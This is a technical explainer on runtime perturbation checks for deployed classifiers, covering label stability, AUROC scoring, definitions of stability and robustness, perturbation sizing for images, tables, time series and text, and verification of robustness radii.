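# Checking a deployed classifier by perturbing its inputs: runtime tests of robustness and stability

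## What a runtime perturbation check does

A classifier is a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes. It may label a photograph of a weld "compliant" or "not compliant", or assign a retinal scan to one of several diseases. A runtime perturbation check tests a classifier while it is in use. It makes several altered copies of an input the classifier has just labelled, runs the classifier on each copy and compares the labels. If they disagree, the surrounding system can hold the prediction back or pass the case to a person. The examples below concern images, but the check can also be applied to text, for instance by substituting a word.

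Before deployment, developers measure a classifier's accuracy on a test set of inputs whose true labels they know. They need a runtime check because after deployment they usually have no true labels to compare its predictions with. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, point out that test accuracy is an average and does not show which predictions to trust, while radiology triage requires that judgement for each image. An average can also hide poor performance on one class. One of their networks classified 63% of retinal scans correctly but recognised only 12% of those that showed drusen, which are deposits under the retina.

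### Scores, confidence and margin

For every input, a neural network classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest logit as the label. The softmax function converts the logits into numbers that look like probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the outputs are positive and add up to one.

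In an invented example, a network assigns a scan to one of four classes. The logits are 2.6 for "normal", 2.1 for "drusen", 0.4 for diabetic macular oedema (a swelling) and −0.5 for choroidal neovascularisation (abnormal growth of blood vessels). Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.57, 0.34, 0.06 and 0.03, so the label is "normal". The softmax confidence, the probability of the top class, is 0.57. The logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits, is 0.5.

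*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, warns against reading 0.57 as a 57% chance that the patient is healthy, because softmax only normalises the scores and often yields overconfident predictions. The score is still useful for picking out doubtful cases if predictions with high confidence are right more often than predictions with low confidence.

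Confidence and margin both come from a single run on the original input, so neither directly shows what the classifier would have output if the patient's head had been tilted by two degrees.

### One scan through the loop

A perturbation check tests a deployed classifier by altering its inputs. Kalita and Singh use six mild perturbation operators, or rules for altering an input. The table shows invented results for their six settings applied to the invented scan.

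| Perturbation operator | Label of the perturbed copy | Softmax confidence | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2° | normal | 0.55 | no |
| Brightness × 1.1 | normal | 0.60 | no |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.01 on pixel values from 0 to 1 | drusen | 0.49 | yes |
| Contrast × 1.1 | normal | 0.59 | no |
| Slight blur | drusen | 0.52 | yes |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | normal | 0.53 | no |

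A flip is a copy whose label differs from the label of the original input. Suppose adding noise lowers the logit for "normal" from 2.6 to 2.3 and raises the logit for "drusen" from 2.1 to 2.45. The two scores have moved by 0.65 relative to each other, which is more than the original margin of 0.5, so the label changes to "drusen". With a margin of 3, the same noise would not have changed the label.

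Four of the six copies keep the label, so the label stability is 4/6, or 0.67. The last step is to decide whether to accept the prediction. If the clinic requires at least five copies to agree with it, the monitor flags the prediction, and a doctor looks at the scan.

Across the convolutional networks that Kalita and Singh tested (the standard older design for images), about 5% of perturbed copies flipped the prediction. On retinal scans, the noise operator alone flipped 22% of predictions. A rule that flagged every prediction with at least one flip would therefore send many predictions to people for review.

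The check also takes more computing time. With six copies plus the original, the classifier runs seven times instead of once. Kalita and Singh measured a slowdown of 8 to 15 times on a laptop graphics card, depending on the network. Ferreira and colleagues consider the repeated runs a main limitation of the method, since many autonomous systems have to respond in real time on limited power.

### Why agreement is not correctness

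The check doesn't use the true diagnosis, so it can run in a clinic without labels, but it can't establish whether the model's diagnosis is correct. It measures what Kalita and Singh call "agreement of the model with itself", which can be high even when the model is wrong.

For the retinal network with 63% accuracy, an average of 91% of the perturbed copies kept their original label. So 37% of the predictions were wrong, but only 9% of the copies flipped. Even if every flip had occurred on a wrong prediction, the wrong predictions would still have kept their label on about three quarters of their copies.

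The training data were part of the cause. Drusen made up 8% of the training scans and normal eyes 47%, whereas the test set held the four classes in equal numbers. Networks trained on that mixture rarely predicted the rare classes, and Kalita and Singh found that the wrong predictions on drusen scans were as stable as any others. This is to be expected, because a network that has not learned to recognise drusen will miss them in both the original scan and a slightly brighter version.

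Instability also doesn't show that a prediction is wrong. In the worked example, the patient may be healthy. The two flips show that the scan lies close to the network's boundary between "normal" and "drusen", where predictions are wrong more often. But the small logit margin already showed this without extra computation. In measurements on ordinary, undisturbed images, the perturbed copies mostly add no information beyond the margin.

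### How to score a monitor

The usual metric for such measurements is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is calculated from a set of predictions whose true labels are known, each with a score that is meant to be higher when the prediction is correct. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

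Suppose three correct predictions have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.4. Of the six pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, the correct one scores higher in all but one, 0.6 against 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong predictions tend to score higher than correct ones. A tie counts as half a pair. Ties matter here because label stability with six copies can take only seven values, from 0/6 to 6/6.

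AUROC does not depend on where anyone sets the alarm threshold, which makes it useful for comparing scores. But it doesn't show how many of the alarms will be false, which matters to an operator. Suppose 100 of 10,000 predictions are wrong, and a threshold catches 80 of them while flagging 10% of the correct ones. This is a respectable monitor, yet 990 of its 1,070 flags are false. When one group is much larger than the other, Ferreira and colleagues recommend a related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes account of how many flags are justified.

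An AUROC also means little unless the reader knows which two groups it compares, because a check can separate one pair of groups well and another badly. Some researchers test whether a monitor can separate unusual inputs from ordinary ones, or attacked inputs from clean ones. Others test whether it can separate wrong predictions from right ones. Ferreira and colleagues argue for the second test because not every unusual input is dangerous and not every ordinary one is safe.

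### Perturbation checks among other runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is any component that runs beside a model and assesses its outputs without access to the true labels. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the monitor receives the model's inputs and outputs and produces an assessment. A separate controller then combines this assessment with the model's output to determine what the system does.

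At a Renault plant, a classifier inspects photographs of welds on rear axles. A monitor measures whether each photograph is too dark, too bright or too blurred, without making perturbed copies. It checks these properties because tests on altered images had shown that the classifier's performance drops sharply outside certain ranges of brightness and blur. In an independent evaluation on 11,000 images, the monitor caught at least 90% of the photographs with each kind of disturbance, but between 21% and 32% of its alarms were false. Such a monitor detects that a photograph is dark, whereas a perturbation check would test whether the label of that particular weld depends on the brightness.

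Ferreira and colleagues sort monitors by whether they attach to the model's inputs, its internal layers, its outputs, or other sensors such as a second camera. A further group builds the handling of uncertainty into the model itself, for instance by training it to reject some inputs. Perturbation checks count as output monitors, along with thresholds on softmax confidence, comparisons between several models, and checks for objects that flicker in and out of a video. They rest on the hypothesis that the output for a valid input should survive small changes. Some versions randomly alter the model instead of the input. Most uses so far have aimed to detect adversarial inputs, which an attacker has modified to cause an error.

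There is no settled classification of runtime perturbation checks. In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) class a method that compares outputs before and after a transformation as an output monitor, but class one that measures how far an input can move before its label changes as an input monitor. They conclude more broadly that no single monitor covers all the risks, and that monitors relying on outputs are weakened because networks tend to make wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar situations.

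A monitor can also look for fragile decisions without making copies of the input. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) describes one that compares each new decision with all past ones and reports every earlier case where the input was close but the output was not. This needs no extra runs of the classifier, but it can find a problem only if the classifier has already received a similar input, whereas a perturbation check generates similar inputs itself.

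### "Stability" and "robustness"

In one usage, stability concerns tiny changes to the input and robustness concerns large ones. The clearest published version is in *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It defines a model f as stable if it keeps its input-output relations under small perturbations: if ‖x′ − x‖ < δ then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε, where δ and ε are small. Robustness is the ability to "maintain its level of performance under all foreseeable conditions". EASA asks developers to verify both, giving sensor noise as the example for stability, and snow, fog, unfamiliar data and adversarial cases as examples for robustness. This verification happens before deployment and does not check each input in service.

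Other sources distinguish robustness from stability differently. The international standard on formal methods, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), treats stability as one of several robustness properties and doesn't limit the size of the change. A later part of the same series, still a draft (ISO/IEC, 2025), defines stability as the ability "to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input", so even a severe perturbation would qualify if it were specified. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) uses "local robustness" to mean that a label stays the same under slight changes to one input, and reports that ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard in preparation, calls the same property stability.

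Other authors use "robustness" for behaviour under small changes. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) review the definitions and find that they roughly share the idea that "small changes in input cause small changes in output", which is close to what EASA calls stability. They consider this too abstract to be useful until someone specifies which performance must hold up and against which changes. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) notes that some texts, including a draft from the US standards agency NIST, reserve "robustness" for how well a model works in other settings and call sensitivity to small changes "reliability".

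Testing stability requires no labels because it only compares one output with another. Robustness, as EASA and ISO/IEC define it, concerns performance, and measuring performance requires true labels, which a system in operation does not have. A runtime robustness test can therefore only check whether the predicted label stays the same under a strong perturbation, which is a proxy for robustness as the standards define it.

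From here on, a stability test is a runtime check with perturbations so small that no sensible decision should change. A robustness test is a runtime check with perturbations near the limit of what the model is required to withstand. At the Renault plant, a stability test might brighten a photograph by a barely visible amount, and a robustness test would darken it to the edge of the range in which the classifier is supposed to work. This usage is closest to EASA's and is not universal. There doesn't seem to be a standard design that runs both tests together under these names. The closest design may be a 2023 traffic-sign system, described by Schotschneider and colleagues, that combines separate monitors for robustness, interpretability and uncertainty. The pairing described here combines definitions from standards for verification before deployment with the loop from research on detecting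 errors and attacks.

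## Choosing the perturbations and setting their size

### The true label has to survive

A perturbation check treats a flip as a warning, which makes sense only if the correct answer is the same for the perturbed copy as for the original. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls a perturbation label-preserving if it leaves the true label unchanged. A large change in the output must then come from the model's sensitivity. In the paper's mathematical setting, the true label depends on one known direction in the input space, and a perturbation preserves the label exactly when it is at right angles to that direction. Nobody knows such a direction for images of welds or retinas, so the designer of the check has to judge whether a blurred image of a weld still shows what the original showed.

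That judgement can fail even for small changes. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues used a verifier, a program that searches the inputs within a set distance of an image for one that the network labels differently. For one network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the verifier found 695 such inputs from about 1,000 images. The researchers looked at the altered digits and found the new label defensible in 79 cases. For example, the network labelled an altered 0 as a 6, and the image resembled both digits. The 79 cases are 11% of the 695, although the paper gives the rate as 12.86%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the rate was 5.67%. Random noise of the same size would probably produce fewer ambiguous digits, because a verifier searches specifically for changes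 that flip the label.

The usual test raises some false alarms because it accepts only one label as correct. Afzal and colleagues also let nine other networks vote on each digit and accepted every label that at least three of them chose. This lowered the false alarm rate on the same MNIST network to 3.22%. Running nine extra networks on every input would add a lot of computation to a runtime monitor.

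A useful perturbation either imitates something that happens in operation or goes to a limit that someone has stated. A change that preserves the label can still be pointless. For example, an upside-down photograph of a sound weld still shows a sound weld, but a camera bolted to the production line will never produce such a photograph. Scher and Trügler, in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, imitate what happens in operation and suggest noise, measurement errors, drifting data and mistakes in data processing as candidates. In their example, an insurer's model has rejected a customer. If the customer complains, the insurer would like to show that slightly different entries on the form would have led to the same decision. Random changes to the form would settle the dispute only if they could really have occurred.

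### A case simple enough to solve

The effect of perturbation size is easiest to see in a two-class classifier with a linear score, g(x) = w·x + b. It assigns one class when g is positive and the other when g is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where g is zero, and an input x with a positive score lies at a distance r = g(x)/‖w‖ from it.

Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every feature. The noise moves the input in all directions at once, but only the movement at right angles to the boundary affects the label. That part of the movement is itself Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation s, however many features there are. The label flips when it carries the input more than r towards the boundary, so

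P(flip) = Φ(−r/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table gives this probability for inputs at three distances.

| Distance to the boundary | s = 0.1 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| r = 1 | about 0 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| r = 3 | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.07 |

The noise size s determines what the test measures. With s = 0.1, the check picks out inputs that lie almost on the boundary but can't distinguish an input at distance r = 1 from one at r = 3. With s = 1, it can distinguish all three. As s grows further, every flip probability approaches 0.5 and the check stops distinguishing between inputs.

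The distance between a perturbed copy and the original is a poor guide to whether the label will change. In a space with d features, noise of standard deviation s moves an input by about s√d. With 10,000 features and s = 0.1, a typical copy ends up 10 units away, ten times as far as the boundary at r = 1, but the label practically never changes. A step of just over 1 unit straight towards the boundary would change it, which is why random and worst-case perturbations can give such different results for the same model.

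The flip probability also depends on the shape of the boundary. Scher and Trügler solve the linear case and one where the boundary has a corner, because the model assigns a class only if two features both exceed their thresholds. If an input clears each threshold by 1 and the noise has s = 1, it keeps its label only if neither feature falls below its threshold, which has a probability of 0.84 × 0.84, or 0.71. The flip probability is therefore 0.29, compared with 0.16 for a straight boundary at the same distance. Nobody can write down the boundaries of real networks, so a monitor has to estimate the probability by making perturbed copies of the input and counting flips.

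### What six mild image operators did

Kalita and Singh measured how strongly each of their six operators acts, using four convolutional networks and four image sets: CIFAR-10, the OCTMNIST retinal scans, STL-10 (larger photographs of objects) and Intel-Scene (photographs of landscapes and streets). In each cell below, the first number is the average Euclidean distance between each original image and its perturbed copy at the network's input, and the second is the percentage of predictions that flipped.

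| Images (width in pixels) | Rotation | Brightness | Noise | Contrast | Blur | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32) | 15.2 / 9.8% | 19.1 / 2.8% | 2.6 / 6.1% | 7.6 / 2.5% | 5.5 / 9.1% | 9.3 / 21.7% |
| STL-10 (96) | 39.0 / 3.6% | 18.0 / 0.9% | 2.6 / 1.8% | 7.7 / 0.7% | 5.3 / 2.2% | 8.5 / 5.1% |
| Intel-Scene (150) | 50.9 / 5.2% | 18.1 / 1.2% | 2.6 / 2.0% | 8.0 / 1.1% | 7.6 / 2.5% | 7.5 / 3.2% |
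| OCTMNIST (28) | 0.0 / 0.0% | 8.3 / 3.7% | 2.6 / 21.9% | 5.4 / 3.6% | 6.1 / 14.9% | 0.6 / 2.3% |

As in the linear case, distance is a poor predictor of the flip rate. JPEG compression moved the CIFAR-10 images about half as far as brightening did (9.3 against 19.1) but flipped 21.7% of the labels, against 2.8% for brightening. The noise operator moved images by 2.6 on all four sets, but its flip rate ranged from 1.8% to 21.9%. So giving two operators the same distance doesn't make them equally severe, and a setting that is mild for one set of images may be harsh for another. JPEG works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and each block covers a sixteenth of a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide. This may be part of the reason that JPEG compression affected CIFAR-10 most.

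The zeros for rotation on the retinal scans occur because the images are too small for a 2° turn to change them. The rotation gives each new pixel the value of the nearest old one. In an image 28 pixels wide, a 2° turn shifts even the corner pixels by less than half a pixel in each direction, so every pixel keeps its value. At a width of 32, the outermost pixels shift by slightly more than half a pixel, and the image does change. One in six copies of the retinal scans was therefore identical to the original, so its label could not flip. This makes the networks look slightly more stable than they are. On average, 92.3% of all copies kept their label, but only 90.7% of the copies that differed from the original did. Checking that every operator alters the input before counting its agreement as evidence would avoid this problem.

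Kalita and Singh also tested whether altered images keep their true label. They took 20 altered copies for each operator from each of the three sets of photographs, 360 in all, and added 60 unaltered images. They then asked a vision-language model (an AI model that can describe pictures) to name the class of each image without seeing the original label. It gave the original class for all 420. This is reassuring for photographs as a whole, but with only 20 copies per combination of operator and set, the true failure rate for any one combination could still be as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level. No human raters took part, and the check left out the retinal scans, where a layperson could not easily tell whether a slight blur had hidden something.

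The choice of operators also affects which model looks most stable. Kalita and Singh ranked their networks by average consistency, a score that combines label stability with the change in confidence. They then repeated the ranking with fewer operators and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.44 with one operator, 0.68 with three and 0.88 with five. A comparison of two models using only one operator, such as noise, could easily come out differently with another. Making all the operators stronger does not help either, because stronger settings made the score worse at finding errors.

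### Finding the upper limit

A robustness test needs a limit on the size of its perturbations. One way to set it is to degrade images before deployment and find where the classifier's performance drops. In the Renault weld inspection that Kaakai and Raffi describe, engineers and company representatives first agreed that brightness and blur affect the classifier most. They then ran the classifier on altered photographs and tracked its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They set the edge of the permitted range where the score dropped sharply.

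LNE, a French testing and certification body, measured the precision and recall of the monitor built on these ranges for each kind of disturbance. Precision is the share of alarms that were justified, and recall is the share of degraded photographs that set off an alarm.

| Disturbance | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Horizontal motion blur | 0.68 | 0.96 |
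| Too dark | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Too bright | 0.75 | 1.00 |

LNE counted a photograph as degraded if its disturbance was medium or strong, whether or not the classifier had misclassified the weld. The figures therefore do not measure how many misclassifications the monitor would prevent.

If a robustness test perturbs each acceptable photograph to the edge of these ranges, the size of the perturbation depends on the photograph. Suppose the permitted average brightness runs from 60 to 200 on a scale of 0 to 255. The monitor could darken a photograph by 60% if its average brightness is 150, but by only 25% if it is 80. Halving the brightness of every photograph would take the second one to 40, which is below the range in which the classifier is claimed to work.

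Limits of this kind depend on what the model can do, so a fragile model gets a narrow range and an easy test. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) sets the limit by what people can do instead. In its experiments, 2,000 participants looked for cars in images altered in eight ways, including blur, frost, brightness and JPEG compression, and their answers gave the range of change that human vision tolerates. Within this range, a vision system should stay correct or, in a second version of the requirement, keep its prediction. The second version needs no labels, so it suits a runtime check. Human tolerance is a sensible standard for recognising cars, but a less obvious one for tasks where the machine is supposed to see more than people do.

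### Tables

A row in a table might hold a person's age, income and marital status, and no single amount of noise suits all three. Scher and Trügler describe the possible errors with a probability distribution that can differ from row to row. For example, a temperature sensor may be less accurate in the heat than in the cold, and a percentage can't fall below 0. If errors in two features tend to occur together, a covariance matrix records this. For a category such as marital status, they use a transition matrix, which gives the probability that a recorded value should have been each of the other values. The monitor draws perturbed copies of the row from this distribution.

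Scher and Trügler tried this on a network that predicts whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria is below 10 kilometres. Its inputs are ten weather variables from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather on a coarse grid. The reanalysis supplies ten alternative versions of the weather for every hour, and the spread among them shows how uncertain the inputs were. From these versions they calculated a separate covariance matrix for each prediction. Most predictions hardly ever flipped, and none flipped in more than half of the perturbed copies. Few applications come with such good information about input errors. In an experiment on measurements of iris flowers, the researchers had to assume a distribution, and the robustness estimates changed when they changed the assumed correlations but kept the total variance the same. On radar measurements, the same change made almost no difference.

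Scher and Trügler limit their method to inputs with few features because, they argue, sampling a space with many dimensions would take too many copies. This seems too pessimistic for estimating the share of copies whose prediction flips. The standard error of that share depends on the number of copies, not the number of features. It is at most 0.005 with the 10,000 copies they used in their experiments on simple datasets, and at most about 0.2 with six. Describing realistic errors does become harder with more features, because an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 values that may vary together.

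A designer without a record of past errors can scale the noise to the spread of the data. In *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) set the noise for each numeric feature to a fixed percentage of its standard deviation and preserve the correlations between features. In an adaptive version, they use less noise where the data are dense and more where they are sparse. They tested three models that predict whether credit card customers in Taiwan will default. With noise at 5% of the standard deviation, preserving the correlations made the outputs move 12% to 17% more than independent noise did, because related features such as successive monthly bills all shifted the same way. The adaptive version, also nominally at 5%, cut the movement to about 30% of its former size.

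Small noise can leave a whole-number feature unchanged, like the rotation that did nothing. Prakash and colleagues round a perturbed count to the nearest integer, so noise smaller than 0.5 has no effect. If a count has a standard deviation of 2, noise set to 5% of that has a standard deviation of 0.1 and would almost never change the count. They had to increase the noise for such features by hand.

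Categories are even harder to perturb, since changing one is rarely a small step. If a table contains both season and temperature, changing "summer" to "winter" while leaving the temperature at 30 degrees produces a row that describes no real day. Prakash and colleagues generally advise against perturbing categories. Where a test needs it, they treat two categories as close if their average outcomes are similar, and they allow only combinations that occur in the training data. The limit on combinations keeps out impossible rows, but similar averages can be misleading, because two groups can have the same default rate for different reasons. Including categories also changed the results. With numeric noise alone, the boosted decision tree model's output changed slightly more than the neural network's, but once categories varied too, the neural network was the least stable of the three models.

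Particle physicists have an unusually good basis for choosing the size of a perturbation, because they already estimate the uncertainty of their detectors. *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (2026) alters each feature of a recorded collision within its uncertainty, which grows with the size of the measured value, and reports the share of collisions whose classification changes. This share is higher than chance errors would produce, because the method searches for damaging combinations of changes. The method also keeps the overall distribution of each feature intact, so a physicist checking the features one at a time would not notice the changes.

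### Time series

Longuet and colleagues worked with a classifier for detecting faults in reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a satellite. Its inputs are time series of a wheel's speed and friction. Experts on the equipment helped choose perturbations with a physical meaning: random noise, a slow drift like that of an ageing sensor, gaps from lost transmissions and a change in the scale of the whole signal.

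The researchers compared the sizes of the perturbations using the signal-to-noise ratio, which is 10·log₁₀ of the power of the original signal divided by the power of the change. Scaling a signal by 10% gives a ratio of 20 decibels. At 35 decibels the change has a typical size of just under 2% of the signal. They tested scaling at ratios down to 20 decibels and the other perturbations at ratios down to 35, because the classifier always failed to keep its labels below those values. These limits, like Renault's, are based on the model's behaviour. The ratio can't be calculated when data are missing, so to test gaps they removed between 0.1% and 50% of the measurements, which made little difference for most classes.

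At a similar signal-to-noise ratio, the networks were much more robust to uniform noise than to Gaussian noise, and least robust to Poisson noise, which comes in uneven jumps. Scaling by more than 2% often changed the label, but many of these changes were between degrees of urgency of the same fault. Results improved for every perturbation when the researchers checked only whether the classifier still detected a fault. A designer therefore has to decide which label changes matter as well as which perturbations to use.

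### Text

Changes to text can't be measured as simply as a 10% increase in an image's brightness, and replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, tested a language model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced words with neighbours in an embedding, which represents words as lists of numbers and places words with similar uses close together. Each replacement had to have a similarity above 0.65 to the original word, and they generated up to 1,000 variants of each sentence. In a separate test, they imitated typing errors by replacing each character in turn with every other letter of the alphabet. The better of their two versions of the model correctly classified 97.18% of the variants with replaced words and 94.61% of those with typing errors.

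Levy and colleagues suggest that typing errors do more damage because they break up the word fragments that the model reads. But the comparison is hard to interpret because they report no human check that the variants kept their meaning. Embeddings often place "good" near "bad" because both words appear in similar sentences. If a swap turns praise into criticism, the model should change its answer, but the test would count the change as a failure. A single wrong letter can also reverse the meaning, as when "the plot is not dull" becomes "the plot is now dull".

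Noise can also be added to a sentence's embedding, the numbers that represent the whole sentence. *Label Forensics* (2025) describes a method that adds Gaussian noise to the embedding, turns the result back into text and gives that text to the classifier. The method sets the amount of noise by binary search. If more than, say, 70% of the variants keep the label, it tries more noise, and otherwise less, until it is close to the largest amount that meets this threshold. This gives each sentence its own noise size without human judgement. But the search only checks whether the classifier's own label changes, so a classifier that ignores the word "not" would tolerate a lot of noise, including noise that reverses the sentence's meaning. Someone would still have to read a sample of the variants before using such a size in a fair test.

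## Testing stability with very small perturbations

If a slightly altered copy of an input gets a different label, the label changes somewhere on the straight line between the two, so the decision boundary is no further from the original than the copy is. A label change after a smaller perturbation therefore sets a tighter limit on the distance to the boundary. A change after Kalita and Singh's noise operator places the boundary within 2.6 units of the original, while a change after their 2° rotation of an STL-10 photograph places it only within about 39 units on average.

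### The flip inequality

A flip also limits how large the logit margin can have been. Let z be the logits of the original input, z′ those of the perturbed copy, and Δ = z′ − z the change. Its length ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the scores. Kalita and Singh prove that if the label flips, the original margin γ satisfies

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖.

Call the original label a. The proof takes five steps.

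1. A flip means that some other class b now scores at least as high as a, so z′_b ≥ z′_a.
2. On the original input, a was ahead of every other class by at least the margin, so z_a − z_b ≥ γ.
3. To catch up, b must have gained at least that lead on a, so Δ_b − Δ_a ≥ γ.
4. The gain is at most the sum of the two changes without their signs, so γ ≤ |Δ_a| + |Δ_b|.
5. For any two numbers p and q, (p + q)² ≤ 2(p² + q²), because the right side exceeds the left by (p − q)². Hence |Δ_a| + |Δ_b| ≤ √2 · √(Δ_a² + Δ_b²). The two squares are only part of the sum inside ‖Δ‖, so the right side is at most √2 · ‖Δ‖.

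The proof makes no assumption about the network or the perturbation. It holds for any classifier that chooses the class with the highest score.

A hypothetical weld classifier has the classes "sound", "porous" and "cracked". For one photograph the logits are 3.0, 2.2 and 0.5, so the label is "sound" and the margin is 0.8. The table shows three perturbed copies.

| Change in the three logits | New logits | √2 · ‖Δ‖ | Label |
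|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5, +0.4, +0.1 | 2.5, 2.6, 0.6 | 0.92 | porous |
| +0.5, +0.4, +0.1 | 3.5, 2.6, 0.6 | 0.92 | sound |
| −0.3, +0.3, +0.1 | 2.7, 2.5, 0.6 | 0.62 | sound |

The copy labelled "porous" satisfies the inequality, since the margin of 0.8 is less than 0.92. The copy in the middle row changed by the same length but kept its label because its two leading scores rose together, so a large change can flip the label but does not always do so. In the last row, √2 · ‖Δ‖ is below the margin, so no change of that length, in any direction, could have flipped the label. The factor √2 cannot be smaller, because if "sound" loses 0.4 and "porous" gains 0.4, √2 · ‖Δ‖ is exactly 0.8 and the two classes tie at 2.6.

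The inequality becomes a guarantee if the designer knows how fast the logits can change. Suppose the logits never move by more than L times the distance the input moves, where L is called a Lipschitz constant. Then no perturbation of length ε or less can change the predicted class of an input whose margin is above √2 · L · ε. For most trained networks, however, the provable values of L are too large for this guarantee to be useful.

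### Random and worst-case directions

In the linear example of the previous section, random noise could move an input ten times the distance to the boundary and almost never flip its label. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how general this is by comparing the length r of the shortest change that flips the label with the distance an input must move in a random direction before its label flips.

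If the boundary is flat, only the part of a step perpendicular to it changes the input's distance from it. In a space with d dimensions, the part of a random step along any fixed direction is typically about 1/√d of the step's length, so the input must travel roughly r√d to reach a boundary at distance r. For a colour image with 150,000 values, random noise typically has to be about 400 times as long as the worst-case change, though single random directions can differ from this figure a good deal.

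Fawzi and colleagues also studied a case between these extremes, in which an attacker is limited to m randomly chosen directions but can search for the best combination of them. The required length is then about r√(d/m), which is only ten times the worst-case length when m is 1% of d. A perturbation can thus be mostly random and still change the classification while being hard to see.

Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four image networks, using 1,000 images for each and values of m from 1% to 100% of d. On average, the measured lengths were 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones. This agreement is close, but the measurements did not cover purely random noise, where m is 1. The theorem for curved boundaries also allows less curvature there, because its limit shrinks in proportion to m/d. The researchers plotted two-dimensional slices through the input space instead of measuring the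 curvature, and the boundaries looked nearly flat except where two of them met. Their only example of purely random noise was a photograph of a cauliflower, which the network classified as an artichoke once the noise was clearly visible.

Passing a random stability test does not rule out a harmful input nearby. Suppose an image with 150,000 values lies 0.05 units from a flat boundary, and a monitor adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each value. Each noisy copy lands about 3.9 units from the original, nearly 80 times as far as the boundary, but the chance that its label flips is only Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million. A monitor that made a thousand copies would almost certainly see no flip. A change of just over 0.05 units in the right direction would flip the label. Spread over the whole image, that change would average about a thirtieth of one brightness step on the usual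 scale of 0 to 255.

Testing more perturbed copies gives a better estimate of how often random noise flips the label, but it doesn't measure the distance to the nearest flip. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) calls the share of nearby inputs that keep the label "probabilistic local robustness", a measure that earlier researchers introduced because the exact calculation is often intractable for large networks. This measure is appropriate if the expected disturbance is random, as sensor noise roughly is. Even a share of 99.9999% is weak protection against someone who searches for the worst direction in which to perturb the input.

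### Computing the distance to the boundary

A verifier can prove that no harmful input lies within a given distance of the one being checked. In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) proposed running a verifier on each input as it arrives to find the input's robustness radius, the largest η such that changing each pixel value by at most η never changes the label.

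Their verifier only checks whether the radius is at least a given value, so they found the radius by binary search. The search starts with a range from 0 to 0.256 and tests the midpoint. If the verifier confirms that the label can't change within that radius, the search continues in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. It stops when the range is narrower than 0.001, after eight or nine checks.

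A complete verifier always gives the exact answer. An incomplete one is faster but sometimes fails to prove a property that holds. The search treats that failure as a "no", so the resulting radius can be too small but never too large.

Liu and colleagues based their monitor on two observations. The radii of correctly classified inputs often followed a normal distribution, and they were much larger on average than those of misclassified or attacked inputs. For a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits with 98.62% accuracy, the average approximate radius was 0.0175 for correctly classified digits, 0.0064 for misclassified ones, and between 0.0011 and 0.0055 for four kinds of attacked digits. Each average comes from only ten inputs.

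The simplest monitor rejects every input whose radius is below a threshold. A threshold of 0.01 rejected 75% of misclassified digits, 3% of correctly classified digits, and between 95% and 100% of attacked digits, depending on the attack, in tests on 100 digits of each kind. The monitor therefore detects these attacks well, but when there are no attacks, only 1.38% of this network's predictions are wrong, so about three out of four rejected inputs would have been classified correctly.

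The method did worse on photographs. A small CIFAR-10 network with 74% accuracy had an average radius of 0.0017 for correctly classified images and 0.0009 for misclassified ones. Images altered with the fast gradient sign method, a simple one-step attack, also averaged about 0.0017, so the radius could not separate them from correctly classified images. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network's low accuracy is the cause. The type of attack probably matters too, because the fast gradient sign method takes a step of fixed size and can land well beyond the decision boundary. An attack that searches for the smallest successful change ends just across the boundary, where the radius is tiny.

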